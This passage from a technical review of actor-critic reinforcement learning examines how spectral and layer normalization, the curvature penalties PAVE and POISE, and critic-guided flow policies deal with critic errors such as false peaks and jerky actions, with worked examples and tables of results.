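Gogianu and colleagues doubt that smoothness explains the gains in Atari. In tests on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, they measured how steeply the critic changed with the state. Rosca reports that normalizing the second-to-last layer made the critic smoother in about 75% of settings, but smoothness was only weakly related to score, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.45 in four games. At best, a carefully tuned gradient penalty made no difference.

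They then left the network unchanged and altered only the training updates. One version divided the gradients by the singular values that spectral normalization would have used. Adam, the optimizer, divides each parameter's average gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant ε. Dividing all gradients by a factor ρ shrinks both the average and the estimate, so the only effect is to make ε act as if it were ρ times larger. For example, if a gradient's usual size is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, the step is 91% of the length it would have without ε. With ρ = 10, it is 50%.

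This change recovered the benefit of spectral normalization. It helped even when it used the singular values of all the hidden layers, whereas networks with spectral normalization on all those layers failed to train. In these games, smaller updates seem to have helped, and limiting the function's steepness seems to have been harmful.

Spectral normalization also helps some actors that never follow the critic's slope. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it with a multi-agent version of PPO, whose critic estimates only the value of states. With sparse rewards, agents trained with normalized critics won clearly more often on two of three StarCraft maps. On warehouse tasks, they learned slightly faster but reached about the same final performance. Each result is an average of only four runs.

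Changing the optimizer alone may still not be enough for an actor trained on the critic's gradient. Rosca tried the same optimizer changes on image generators, which learn from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, much as an actor learns from a critic. The changes did not work as well as spectral normalization. The comparison is imperfect because a discriminator ends in a function that flattens at both ends, and a critic normally doesn't. Rosca suggests that normalization helps by keeping the discriminator's output away from those flat parts. Bjorck and colleagues did not test optimizer changes alone, so their gains could come from a smoother critic, steadier updates or both.

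### Layer normalization limits height

Layer normalization takes the outputs h of a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

ĥ = (h − mean) / √(variance + ε)

A learned scale and shift usually follow. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, point out that this limits the critic's estimate even at actions far from the data. Without the learned scale and shift, n normalized outputs form a vector no longer than √n, and ReLU can only shorten it. If the last layer has weights w and no bias, then

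|Q̂(s,a)| ≤ √n · ‖w‖

Ball and colleagues give the limit on the critic's estimate as ‖w‖, which assumes the normalized vector has length 1. With 256 outputs, the usual layer normalization formula makes the limit 16 times larger, but their argument still holds because the estimate can't keep growing as the action moves away from the data.

The limit must be at least as high as the highest correct value in any state. If that value is 100, the limit is far too high to prevent a false peak of 1.31, as in the worked example.

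The slope has no comparable limit. Suppose a layer has two outputs, x and −x, with x = a − 0.7, where a is the action. After normalization the first becomes x / √(x² + ε). With ε = 0.00001, it rises from −0.95 to 0.95 as the action moves from 0.69 to 0.71, and its slope at 0.7 is about 316. The output stays between −1 and 1, but it is far steeper than the false bump. The larger networks of Bjorck and colleagues had layer normalization in every block, but their gradients still exploded.

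Layer normalization is good at keeping value estimates from diverging. Ball and colleagues trained SAC online with half of each batch drawn from an offline dataset. The critic's values could diverge on complex tasks, and layer normalization in the critic prevented this without forcing the actor to stay near the data.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace the divergence to a feedback loop. Raising the estimate at a recorded action also raises it at the next state's preferred action, which raises the training target. Suppose that, for one recorded step, each increase of 1 in the estimate raises the next state's estimate by k. The target then rises by γk, and if γk is above 1, the estimate never reaches the target. With γ = 0.99 and k = 1.05, the target rises by about 1.04. In their experiments, the preferred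 action always moved to the edge of the action range. Layer normalization weakens the link between distant actions, and it kept offline training stable even with 1% of the data.

Part of layer normalization's benefit may again come from easier training. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding it to TD3+BC's critic made learning faster and steadier on two robots, and adding it to the actor as well helped further. Normalizing the actor does not limit the critic's height, so the further gain probably has another cause, but the test had only three runs per setting.

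### The 2024 comparison

Most of these studies test one remedy on one set of tasks. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared many remedies within SAC. They chose three from each of three groups and tested every combination of at most one per group:

- pessimistic critics: the minimum of two critics, and two methods that adjust the degree of pessimism during training
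- network regularizers: layer normalization, spectral normalization, and weight decay, which keeps weights small
- methods that keep a network able to learn: periodic resets of all its parameters, a different activation function, and an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss

This gave 64 versions of SAC. Each ran 10 times on 14 tasks, seven from the DeepMind control suite and seven from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects. Runs used either 2 or 16 training updates per environment step. The network regularizers applied only to the critic, and spectral normalization only to its last hidden layer.

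Layer normalization was the best network regularizer on the control suite and was essential on its two hardest tasks, making a simulated dog trot and run. With layer normalization and resets, SAC performed almost as well as a strong model-based method on those tasks. But layer normalization did very poorly on Meta-World. Spectral normalization was more reliable across both benchmarks, and on Meta-World it was among the best methods with 16 updates per step but not with 2. Resets were the most reliable remedy with 16 updates. Weight decay did little alone but worked well with resets.

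Pessimistic critics often lowered returns once the agent had another kind of regularization. Taking the minimum of two critics could help on the control suite's locomotion tasks, but it clearly hurt on Meta-World. It also lowered returns on the control suite's hopping task, and neither resets nor layer normalization restored them. These results qualify the 2018 ablation of TD3, in which removing the minimum greatly lowered returns on Ant. Those critics had no normalization, and the minimum may have compensated for that.

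Nauman and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with returns from five rollouts. Layer and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than the pessimistic methods did, even though those methods are designed to reduce it. On most tasks, agents that overestimated less tended to get higher returns. On the dog tasks, the size of the critic's training gradients predicted returns better than overestimation did, and only the two normalization methods kept those gradients from growing too large.

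The rollouts measure the error at the actor's own actions. They would give the same result for a false peak as for a critic that is too high at every action, so the study doesn't show that normalization removed peaks. Its results also may not hold for camera images. In a small test with three runs per task, layer normalization raised the return on the hopping task from 75 to 116 but lowered it from 173 to 88 on a task with a two-link pendulum.

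### Normalized critics still prefer the edge

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested which actions get the highest values from a normalized critic. The researchers trained critics on recorded actions only, then trained a policy to find each critic's highest value. On Hopper medium data, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 in size, where 1 is the largest possible. The policy's actions averaged 0.95 without layer normalization and 0.94 with it. On three other datasets, the policy's actions were at 0.98 or 0.99 either way.

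Outside the range of its training data, a ReLU network tends to continue any trend in a straight line. Layer normalization makes the output level off eventually, but it can still be highest at the edge of the action range.

The proposed method, PARS, therefore multiplies the rewards by a large constant. Combined with layer normalization, this makes the network distinguish more finely between actions, so raising the estimate at a recorded action raises the estimates at distant actions less. PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, so that its estimates tend to fall toward the edge of that range. Both changes target errors beyond the recorded actions, which the paper considers harder to control than errors between them. A false bump in a gap between recorded actions, like the one at 0.7, could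 remain despite both changes.

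## Curvature at the chosen action: PAVE and POISE

A critic can also be too flat around its maximum. A small change in the state can then move the best action much further than it would if the maximum were sharp, and an actor that follows the best action outputs jerky commands that waste energy and wear out a robot's motors. Two methods from 2026, PAVE and POISE, try to prevent this by shaping the critic's action curvature (its second derivatives with respect to the action). The tests of both methods included measurements of the critic's shape at the actions the robot takes.

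### How far the preferred action moves

Lee and colleagues based PAVE (policy-aware value-field equalization) on a short derivation. Let a*(s) be the action with the highest estimate at state s, and suppose it lies inside the action range. The action gradient there is zero:

∇a Q̂(s, a*(s)) = 0

This is true at every state, so the left side stays at zero as s changes. A change in the state alters the gradient directly, at a rate given by the mixed state-action derivative ∇²sa Q̂. It also moves a*, which alters the gradient through the curvature ∇²aa Q̂. The two effects must cancel:

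∇²sa Q̂ + ∇²aa Q̂ · ∇s a* = 0, so ∇s a* = −(∇²aa Q̂)⁻¹ · ∇²sa Q̂

If the mixed derivative is at most M, and the critic curves downward by at least μ in every action direction, then changing the state by d moves the preferred action by at most (M/μ) · d.

For example, let the estimate be 1 − a² + s·a, where the state s is a single number near 0. Then M is 1, μ is 2, and the preferred action is s/2, so sensor noise of 0.02 moves it by 0.01. If only the curvature in a is reduced, making the estimate 1 − 0.05a² + s·a, M stays at 1 but μ falls to 0.1. The preferred action becomes 10s, and the same noise moves it by 0.2, a tenth of the whole range.

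Shrinking the whole critic evenly does not make the preferred action more sensitive, because the maxima stay in place and M and μ shrink by the same factor. A penalty increases that sensitivity only if it reduces the curvature proportionally more than the mixed derivative.

Some flatness is also correct. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) notes that the value of every action approaches the value of the state as the time between actions shrinks. A very brief action has little effect, so the true value varies less across actions for a robot that chooses actions 100 times a second than for one that does so 10 times a second.

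The bound applies only while a* moves continuously. If the critic has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny change in the state can change which one is higher, and a* then jumps from one to the other, however sharp the peaks are.

### PAVE's three penalties

PAVE leaves the actor's training unchanged and adds three terms to the critic's loss, all computed at recorded states and actions:

- the squared change in the action gradient when the state shifts by a small random amount
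- the squared change in the action gradient between a state and the next one, at the same action
- max( 0, vᵀ · ∇²aa Q̂ · v + 1 ), where v is a random vector of 1s and −1s

The first two terms reduce M. The third term is above zero unless the critic curves downward enough along v. On average over v, it tests the sum of the second derivatives across the action dimensions, so it can miss a direction in which the critic curves upward. Suppose two action dimensions have second derivatives of −5 and 3, with no interaction between them. Every v then gives −2, and the penalty is zero even though the critic curves upward in the second dimension. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the term controls the sum and not each direction.

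### Concavity at the actions taken

The derivation requires the critic to be strictly concave at the preferred action, meaning it curves downward in every direction. Lee and colleagues checked how often this was true at the actions TD3's actor took. They ran 10 test episodes for each of five training runs per task and computed all the second derivatives at every visited state and action.

| Task | Action dimensions | Strictly concave, ordinary critic | Strictly concave, PAVE |
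|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 47% | 99.5% |
| LunarLander | 2 | 35% | 84% |
| Reacher | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| Hopper | 3 | 26% | 86% |
| Walker | 6 | 14% | 64% |
| Ant | 8 | 17% | 66% |

The paper summarizes this as a rise from 14–47% to 64–100%, but the 14–47% range leaves out Reacher, where the ordinary critic was already concave everywhere the actor went.

The percentages also depend on the critic's activation function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero. Their slope changes only at creases. A ReLU critic shaped like −|a| would not count as strictly concave anywhere, even though it has a peak at 0. Lee and colleagues therefore used SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, in every method they compared, retraining each one. Their results don't carry over directly to the many TD3 critics that use ReLU.

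The test is also harder to pass with more action dimensions. If each of six directions curves downward 72% of the time, independently, all six do so only 14% of the time. Walker's low figure could therefore come from a critic that curves downward in most directions. Pendulum has only one action dimension, yet its ordinary critic failed to curve downward at more than half of the actions taken.

An action inside the range cannot be a local maximum if the critic curves upward there in some direction, because a small move one way or the other along that direction raises the estimate. On every task except Reacher, many of the actor's actions were therefore not on an isolated peak, whether real or false. The main exception is an action at the edge of the range, which can be a maximum without downward curvature. Lee and colleagues say actors rarely reach the edge, but *POISE* (2026) found that 24%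 to 32% of ordinary TD3's actions exceeded 0.95 in magnitude on LunarLander, Pendulum, Hopper and Walker, compared with 3% on Ant.

Strict concavity doesn't show that an action is on a peak either. The function 1 − a² is strictly concave at a = 0.9, but its maximum is at 0. POISE therefore searched uphill from each action for the critic's maximum and measured the distance. The median was about 1.1 on Hopper and 1.2 on both Walker and Ant, but only 0.01 on Reacher. On the three walking robots, the ordinary actor was usually far from the maximum that this search found.

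These measurements are evidence that trained actors don't usually choose the action exactly at a false peak, but they are weaker evidence against false peaks nearby. The false bump in the worked example starts to curve upward only about 0.05 from its top, so an actor kept just beyond that distance by updates for other states would fail the concavity test.

The ordinary critic was strictly concave at a smaller share of the visited actions earlier in training. On Walker, the share was 7% after 200,000 steps and 14% after a million. On LunarLander, it rose from 28% to 33% between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, while the largest mixed derivative grew fourfold.

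### Does flattening make actions jerky?

Both methods measure jerkiness with a smoothness score computed from the frequencies in the action sequence, with more weight on faster oscillations. A lower score means smoother actions.

Lee and colleagues argue that the two penalties on M can backfire without the curvature penalty, because they may flatten the critic. They tested this twice on Walker, once by adding the penalties step by step and once by trying every combination on different hardware.

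| Penalties on Walker | Score, step by step | Score, all combinations | Return, step by step | Return, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.83 | 4,834 | 4,589 |
| Two penalties on M | 1.50 | 2.10 | 4,648 | 5,010 |
| All three | 1.27 | 1.48 | 5,563 | 5,502 |

On their code page for PAVE, Lee and colleagues cite the rise from 1.83 to 2.10 as evidence that the curvature penalty is necessary. But the same two penalties made the actions clearly smoother in the other test and on LunarLander, where the score fell from 1.81 to 1.18. Lee and colleagues did not report the curvature of critics trained with only these two penalties, so it is unclear whether those critics were any flatter. The curvature penalty improved the score in both tests, which supports using it but doesn't show that PAVE fails without it.

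The PAVE paper also compares its method with methods that limit steepness. A plain penalty on the action gradient lowered the largest mixed derivative on Walker from 1,923 to 1,090 but left the share of strictly concave actions at 15%. Spectral normalization of the critic produced almost constant actions and a return of 14. In the POISE experiments, normalizing only the second-to-last layer avoided this collapse. Walker's return was 4,460, close to ordinary TD3's 4,596, and its actions became somewhat smoother.

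### POISE weighs each change by the curvature

PAVE's first two penalties measure how much the action gradient changes, not how far that change moves the preferred action. In the earlier example, noise of 0.02 changes the action gradient by 0.02 in both critics, so the penalty is the same, but the preferred action moves 20 times as far in the flatter critic.

POISE combines the two factors. Let u be the change in the action gradient between s and s' at the same action, and let B be −∇²aa Q̂, which is positive in directions where the critic curves downward. For a small step, the preferred action moves by about B⁻¹u. If the program kept the old preferred action at s', the critic's estimate would fall short of its new maximum by about

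½ · uᵀB⁻¹u

In the example, this loss is 0.0001 for the original critic and 0.002 for the flatter one. POISE penalizes the curvature-weighted energy uᵀB⁻¹u. It also computes this energy for an imaginary step that randomly reverses some coordinates of the real step.

In directions where the critic curves upward, the energy is negative, so minimizing it would encourage that curvature. In nearly flat directions, the energy can grow without limit. POISE therefore replaces each curvature in B with its absolute value or a tenth of the critic's average absolute curvature, whichever is larger. If the curvatures are 2, −0.5 and 0.01, the average absolute curvature is about 0.84, so POISE uses 2, 0.5 and 0.084.

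With absolute values, making an upward curve steeper would also lower the penalty. To prevent this, training treats the replacement as a fixed correction added to B when computing the gradient. Each update then pushes the critic toward downward curvature along the predicted shift, even where it currently curves upward. Letting the gradient pass through the correction worsened LunarLander's score from 0.21 to 1.90, which is worse than ordinary TD3's 1.58.

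A second test is better evidence for the role of curvature than PAVE's ablation. It kept the same penalty but stopped the penalty's gradient from changing the curvature, so training could lower the penalty only by reducing u. The scores on LunarLander, Hopper and Walker were 1.90, 3.05 and 1.70, about as bad as ordinary TD3's. With the full gradient, they were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.36. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on letting the penalty change the curvature.

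POISE also multiplies the energy by the critic's average absolute curvature, so that the penalty scales with the rewards as the critic's ordinary loss does. PAVE's curvature threshold is always 1, which the function 1 − a² meets. Dividing all rewards by 10 changes the correct critic to 0.1 · (1 − a²), which no longer meets the threshold. On LunarLander, multiplying rewards by 10 instead of 0.1 raised PAVE's score from 0.28 to 1.37, while POISE's fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

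### Results on six tasks

The POISE team retrained every method with TD3, using the same five random seeds and SiLU throughout.

| Task | Score, TD3 | Score, PAVE | Score, POISE | Return, TD3 | Return, PAVE | Return, POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.58 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 214 | 252 | 240 |
| Pendulum | 1.90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | −154.5 | −153.6 | −154.4 |
| Reacher | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.044 | −3.36 | −3.57 | −3.36 |
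| Hopper | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 3,595 | 2,840 | 3,208 |
| Walker | 1.82 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 4,596 | 5,501 | 4,503 |
| Ant | 2.16 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 4,856 | 5,583 | 5,559 |

On average, POISE improved the score 5.9-fold and PAVE 2.2-fold. A 14-fold improvement on LunarLander raises POISE's average considerably. The geometric means are 4.5 for POISE and 1.9 for PAVE. POISE's return was 14% higher than ordinary TD3's on Ant and 11% lower on Hopper. On the other four tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

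The team tuned POISE's weight for each task on the same seeds and test episodes used for the reported results. When a single rule, chosen on separate runs, set the weight for every task, the average improvement in smoothness was slightly larger (6.2-fold). But the return on Hopper was 26% below ordinary TD3's, and the gain on Ant shrank to 2%. On five new seeds with the original weights, Hopper's return was 3,504 with POISE and 2,692 with ordinary TD3, a reversal of the first result. The improvement in smoothness is therefore well established, but the effect on returns remains uncertain.

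Smoother actions also made the robots less dependent on frequent action updates. Holding each action for four steps cut POISE's return by 42% on Hopper and 34% on Walker, while the other methods lost 81% to 100% of theirs.

With SAC, the average improvement was only 2.3-fold for POISE and 1.3-fold for PAVE. A likely reason is that the mean of SAC's action distribution can shift gradually even when the critic's highest peak jumps.

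### Several ridges, or one

To see what had changed in the critics, POISE plotted their estimates during test episodes. At each step, it evaluated the critic at 121 points on a line through the chosen action, in the direction in which the robot's actions varied most, and marked the point with the highest estimate.

The ordinary critic had several ridges along this line, and the highest point jumped between them from one step to the next. On Hopper, it moved an average of 0.48 per step. PAVE reduced this to 0.21 and POISE to 0.13, and the POISE critic had a single ridge. The actor also followed the highest point more closely, with a correlation of 0.97 on Hopper versus 0.62 for ordinary TD3. Methods that smooth only the actor's output left the critic's ridges almost unchanged.

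These plots show that ordinary critics have several peaks, at least along one line, but they do not show whether the peaks are false. The team did not compare the estimates on the ridges with the returns from taking those actions. POISE reached similar returns on most tasks without the extra ridges, which suggests that the actions on them had little value, but a ridge could also be real and unnecessary for a good return.

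The M/μ bound does not cover jumps between ridges. It requires downward curvature in every direction, a maximum inside the range, and no jump to another peak. In ordinary critics, the team found that these conditions held together in 1% of tested states on Hopper, 2% on Ant and almost none on Walker. Across 150 critics trained without POISE, the predicted shift B⁻¹u had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with changes in the actor's output, slightly lower than the 0.64 for the size of u alone. Flat maxima may therefore explain less of the jerkiness in ordinary actors than the derivation suggests, even though adding curvature helps.

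### Smoothing and curvature

Gradient penalties and TD3's target policy smoothing both flatten a critic, while PAVE and POISE are designed to keep it curved. How much these aims conflict depends on what gets flattened. Averaging 1 − a² over normally distributed noise lowers it by a constant and leaves its second derivative at −2, so the broad hill keeps the actor's action as stable as before. Averaging the false bump over noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cuts the curvature at its top from 320 to about 4.6. The conflict is greater when the correct peak is also narrow, or when a gradient penalty reduces correct slopes more than it reduces the mixed derivative.

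Preserving curvature has its own drawback when the true value has several peaks. The true value curves upward in the valley between two peaks, but a critic that is strictly concave at every action can have only one peak. *Guide Actor-Critic for Continuous Control* (2017), which presents an earlier method that uses the critic's second derivatives, warns that critics built to be concave everywhere assume a shape the true value may not have. PAVE and POISE only encourage concavity, and only at recorded actions, but they could still erase real valleys on the restricted robots of Jain and colleagues. Neither method has results on such tasks.

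A strongly curved peak can also be false. At 0.696, where the actor in the worked example stops, the critic curves downward by about 320, far beyond PAVE's threshold. With M equal to 1, sensor noise of 0.02 would move this false maximum by only about 0.00006, so the actor would behave very smoothly while choosing the wrong action. Either method would penalize the steep upward curvature on both sides of the bump, but those actions lie in the gap in the data, where neither computes its penalty.

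## Flow policies steered by a critic's gradient

One way to avoid false peaks where data is missing is to start each search from an action that imitates the data and let the critic change it only slightly. Flow policies, which many recent robots use, suit this approach because they build each action in several steps, and the critic's gradient can adjust the action at each step.

### From noise to an action

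A flow policy is a network that turns random noise into an action resembling the recorded ones. Training takes a recorded action a and a random vector z with standard normal entries, and mixes them:

x = (1 − t) · z + t · a, with t between 0 and 1

The network v(s, x, t) learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, and this training does not depend on reward. To act, the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction, for example in ten steps of size 0.1. Different noise leads to different actions, so the policy can represent several clusters of good actions.

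A critic can supply the missing preference. At each step the program adds the critic's gradient g, multiplied by a guidance weight w:

x ← x + 0.1 · ( v(s, x, t) + w · g )

The aim is to sample actions with probability proportional to μ(a|s) · exp(w · Q̂(s,a)), where μ is the behavior policy. The gradient of this log-density with respect to the action is the gradient of log μ plus w times the gradient of Q̂, which resembles the sum that Fisher-BRC builds into its critic. Image generators use the same method with a classifier in place of the critic.

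### Half-formed actions

The simplest choice for g is the critic's gradient at x, but the critic was trained only on finished actions, and x starts as pure noise. With six action dimensions, each limited to values between −1 and 1, about 90% of starting points fall outside the permitted range. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) warns that gradients at such points are unreliable when the data covers only a narrow set of actions.

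A perfect critic would not fully solve this. Suppose the best action is 0.6, and the flow is halfway along a path from noise of −0.2 to an action of 0.8, so x is 0.3. The critic's slope at 0.3 correctly points up toward 0.6, but the finished action of 0.8 needs to come down. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar one-dimensional demonstration, with three clusters of recorded actions and a critic that is exact everywhere. Guidance from the gradient at x ended at a suboptimal action with all three guidance weights tested. Some of this method's failures may therefore have causes other than false peaks.

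The paper's own method, QGF (Q-guided flow), first forecasts the finished action:

â = x + (1 − t) · v(s, x, t)

In the example this gives 0.3 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.8, where the slope has the right sign. QGF uses the critic's gradient at â and omits the chain rule's other factor, the rate at which â changes with x. Including that factor made the guidance more sensitive to small changes in x and usually lowered success.

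### Higher estimates, lower success

The main comparison used simulated robot-arm tasks in four domains, with five tasks each and datasets of 100 million steps. The policy outputs five consecutive actions at once. All methods shared one critic, which learned only from recorded actions, so the guided actions never entered its bootstrapped targets. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

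| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGF | Forecast action | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| QGF-Jacobian | Forecast action, with the chain-rule factor | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| QFQL | Noisy action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| RobustQ | Noisy action, with a critic trained on noisy actions | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
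| BPTT | Finished action, differentiated through every remaining step | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| GradStep | Finished action, moved afterwards | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |

The researchers then compared the actions that the different gradients produced, using 256 observations and four runs on the 20 tasks. The reference was best-of-N sampling, which draws N actions from the imitation policy and keeps the one with the highest critic value. The gradient at noisy actions produced the actions with the highest critic values, above those of the best-of-N actions. These actions were also the farthest from the best-of-N actions and from the nearest recorded action.

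QFQL's actions had higher estimated values than QGF's but led to fewer successes, which is good evidence that the critic overestimated them. It is weaker evidence of false peaks. The experiments measured success over whole episodes, not the return from each guided action, and did not test whether the actions had stopped at a maximum. A critic whose estimates keep rising as actions move away from the data would produce the same results.

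Distance from the data also explains only part of the ranking. BPTT's actions stayed closer to the data than QFQL's, but its mean success was lower, probably because its gradients changed erratically with small changes in x. RobustQ trained its critic on noisy actions but did no better than QFQL on average. Early in the flow process, noise hides most of the action, so such a critic can learn little more than an average value, which has almost no slope. QFQL and QGF performed equally well on the scene tasks, and QFQL did best on the easiest of five goal-reaching domains in a separate test.

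In a preliminary test on the puzzle, QFQL still did worse than QGF when learning continued online, although feedback from the new data should have lowered any false peaks it visited. This fits the one-dimensional demonstration, where the slope at a noisy action is misleading even when the critic has no error.

Increasing the guidance weight improved success on most tasks up to a point, then reduced it. The paper attributes the decline to actions moving away from those in the data. Training the critic on a half or a quarter of the data lowered success on some tasks, while cutting the imitation policy's data by the same amounts made little difference.

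The best-of-N reference is only as good as the critic, so an action close to it isn't necessarily good. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), drawing more candidates steadily raised the predicted advantage of the chosen action while actual success collapsed, although QGF used the same critic effectively.

### Slopes that lead off the data

Forecasting the finished action removes the noise but leaves part of the critic's gradient undetermined. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two action coordinates, u and v, and data in which v is always 0. The critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v agree on every recorded action, but their gradients push the actor in opposite directions along v, and even perfect values on the data can't determine which direction is right.

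RetraQ discards most of that undetermined part. It passes a nearly finished action through the frozen imitation flow, which tends to undo changes that lead away from the data. RetraQ uses the flow's response to small changes in the action to filter the critic's gradient, and after the step the flow pulls the action back toward the data. QGF does better without this kind of chain-rule factor, but RetraQ computes it at a fixed, low noise level, which may be why it helps here.

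On a real plug-insertion task, RetraQ raised an imitation policy's success rate from 55.0% to 76.7% without retraining the policy. Some of the gain may come from a better critic, because its training data was unusually informative. Liu and colleagues returned the robot to the same critical moments, changed the action slightly each time and let the imitation policy finish, so differences in outcome could be traced to the action.

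*Q-VGM* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and applies the critic's gradient only in the last few steps, when little noise is left.

### QF3: a clip around replayed actions

QGF leaves the policy's weights alone. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *QF3*, instead train the flow policy online, and limit how far from a replayed action they evaluate the critic. They mix a replayed action a with noise z as before, and compare the network's prediction v with the direction a − z that leads exactly to a. The critic's gradient is taken at

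a + (1 − t) · clip( v − (a − z), −α, α )

Each coordinate of this point is within (1 − t)α of the replayed action. If the difference in a coordinate exceeds α, the critic does not affect that coordinate in this update, and only the imitation loss pulls the prediction back toward the replayed action.

In the bump example, a replayed action of 0.5 and an α of 0.1 limit the critic's evaluation to actions of at most 0.6. At 0.6, the false bump already gives the critic a slope of about 3.1 instead of the correct −1.2, so the clip does not remove the error. But it stops the actor from jumping straight to the peak. The actor must first produce actions near 0.6, which then enter the buffer with their real outcomes.

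Without the clip, learning collapsed on the simulated Humanoid, even with a learning rate ten times lower. When an unclipped version fine-tuned pretrained manipulation policies, success fell to near zero on a task the policy could already do, but later recovered. The recovery is consistent with corrective feedback, but an undertrained critic at the start could equally explain it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic overestimating actions away from the replay data. But they did not compare the critic's estimates with actual returns, and the clip also limits how strongly the critic can drive the network's predictions. The best α for Humanoid was 2. If actions run from −1 to 1, that allows a departure as wide as the whole range at t = 0, and half as wide on average over t. A clip this loose can hardly keep the actor off a bump between recorded actions, so its main benefit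 on Humanoid may be preventing runaway predictions.

The clip stayed active after the early phase. With α = 0.5, the critic could influence 74% of action dimensions on Ant after 50,000 steps and 85% after 500,000. On Humanoid the share stayed between 81% and 83%.

Fine-tuning used tighter clips. With an α of 0.5, success on a simulated task where two arms throw bottles into a bin rose from 91% to 95%, and successful episodes became 22% shorter. With an α of 0.1 on a dish-loading task, the final policy succeeded on 72% of 50 test episodes, compared with 48% for the original. Both runs also had a separate penalty for departing from the original policy, so the gains cannot be attributed to the clip alone. Kim and colleagues found this penalty important for stability.

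### Value Gradient Flow: a limited number of steps

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, let the imitation policy finish its actions before the critic moves them. The method, VGF, draws five actions, called particles, and updates each one by

aᵢ ← aᵢ + ε · average over j of [ k(aⱼ, aᵢ) · ∇a Q̂(s, aⱼ) ]

The kernel k is 1 for identical actions and shrinks with distance, so each particle's update also uses the critic's slopes at nearby particles. After a few steps, VGF selects the particle with the highest critic estimate. It has no penalty for leaving the data. Instead, the number of steps L and the step size ε limit how far the particles move.

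That limit depends on the critic's slope. If no slope exceeds c, a particle moves at most ε · L · c in each coordinate. With the HalfCheetah settings, ε = 0.05 and L = 3, a particle can move at most 0.3 if the critic has the correct slopes, which are at most 2. The false bump has slopes of up to 11, which raises the limit to 1.65, most of the action range. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the critic is steep, which is also when it matters most for the actor.

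An implementation detail may protect VGF more than the bound does. To save time, Xu and colleagues train a second network to predict the critic's action gradient and fit it only at recorded actions. In the bump example, the slope is negative at every positive action in the data, so the second network would probably predict a negative slope across the gap too and carry a particle past the bump. A particle that happened to finish on the bump could still score higher than the others under the critic.

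The paper's clearest evidence comes from a task with a two-dimensional action, a known reward with two peaks, and data from regions of mediocre reward. Errors in the learned reward led an actor trained against it to poor actions. Best-of-20 sampling improved on the data but stayed within its range, while VGF left that range and reached actions with higher true reward. Because the true reward is known, the experiment shows that a learned estimate misled the actor. But it is a single illustration without bootstrapping, and VGF's success required the learned reward to increase toward better actions outside the data.

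VGF averaged 88.7 on nine walking datasets from the standard offline benchmarks, about the same as the 87.9 its paper lists for Diffusion Q-learning. Its lead was larger on the maze tasks in those benchmarks. On a second benchmark, it was best or tied for best in eight of nine domains. In the ninth, a giant maze, it succeeded 3% of the time, while an older method succeeded 26% of the time.

The best number of steps during training was one for Hopper and Walker2d, three for HalfCheetah and five for the smaller mazes. The number of steps at test time can be set separately, and Xu and colleagues recommend zero when the critic extrapolates badly, which leaves best-of-N sampling. This is sensible, but it requires knowing, or finding out by testing, how far the critic can be trusted. Their scores don't show whether extra steps failed because particles reached false peaks or because the critic's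 values were too high everywhere outside the data.

### FlowDPG: learning from visible failures

*FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets no explicit limit on distance from the demonstrations, on the grounds that exploring beyond them is part of the purpose of reinforcement learning. Like QGF, it takes the critic's gradient at a forecast of the finished action, but it uses that gradient to train the policy. The training target is the forecast plus a step in the gradient's direction. Part of the loss still trains the policy to imitate demonstrations and successful attempts, which partly constrains it.

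The method divides the gradient by its own length, so the size of the step doesn't depend on how steep the critic is. A steep false slope therefore can't cause a huge step. But on a plateau, where the only slope comes from tiny errors in the critic, the target still moves as far as it would on a real slope.

In the main test, a pair of real robot arms had to open an AirPods case, insert both earbuds, close the case and put it down. In 25 attempts each, the success rate was 64% for the imitation policy, 88% for FlowDPG trained on the fixed dataset, and 92% for FlowDPG after further online training. In a repeated evaluation with 50 attempts, online training raised the success rate from 86% to 90%.

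Online training is supposed to correct the policy using visible failures, such as a broken eggshell or a badly seated earbud, which a separate reward network detects in the camera images. But most of the gain came before online training, which added only about one more success per 25 attempts. The eggshell example comes from a second task, scrambling eggs, which Shi and colleagues evaluated only after offline training.

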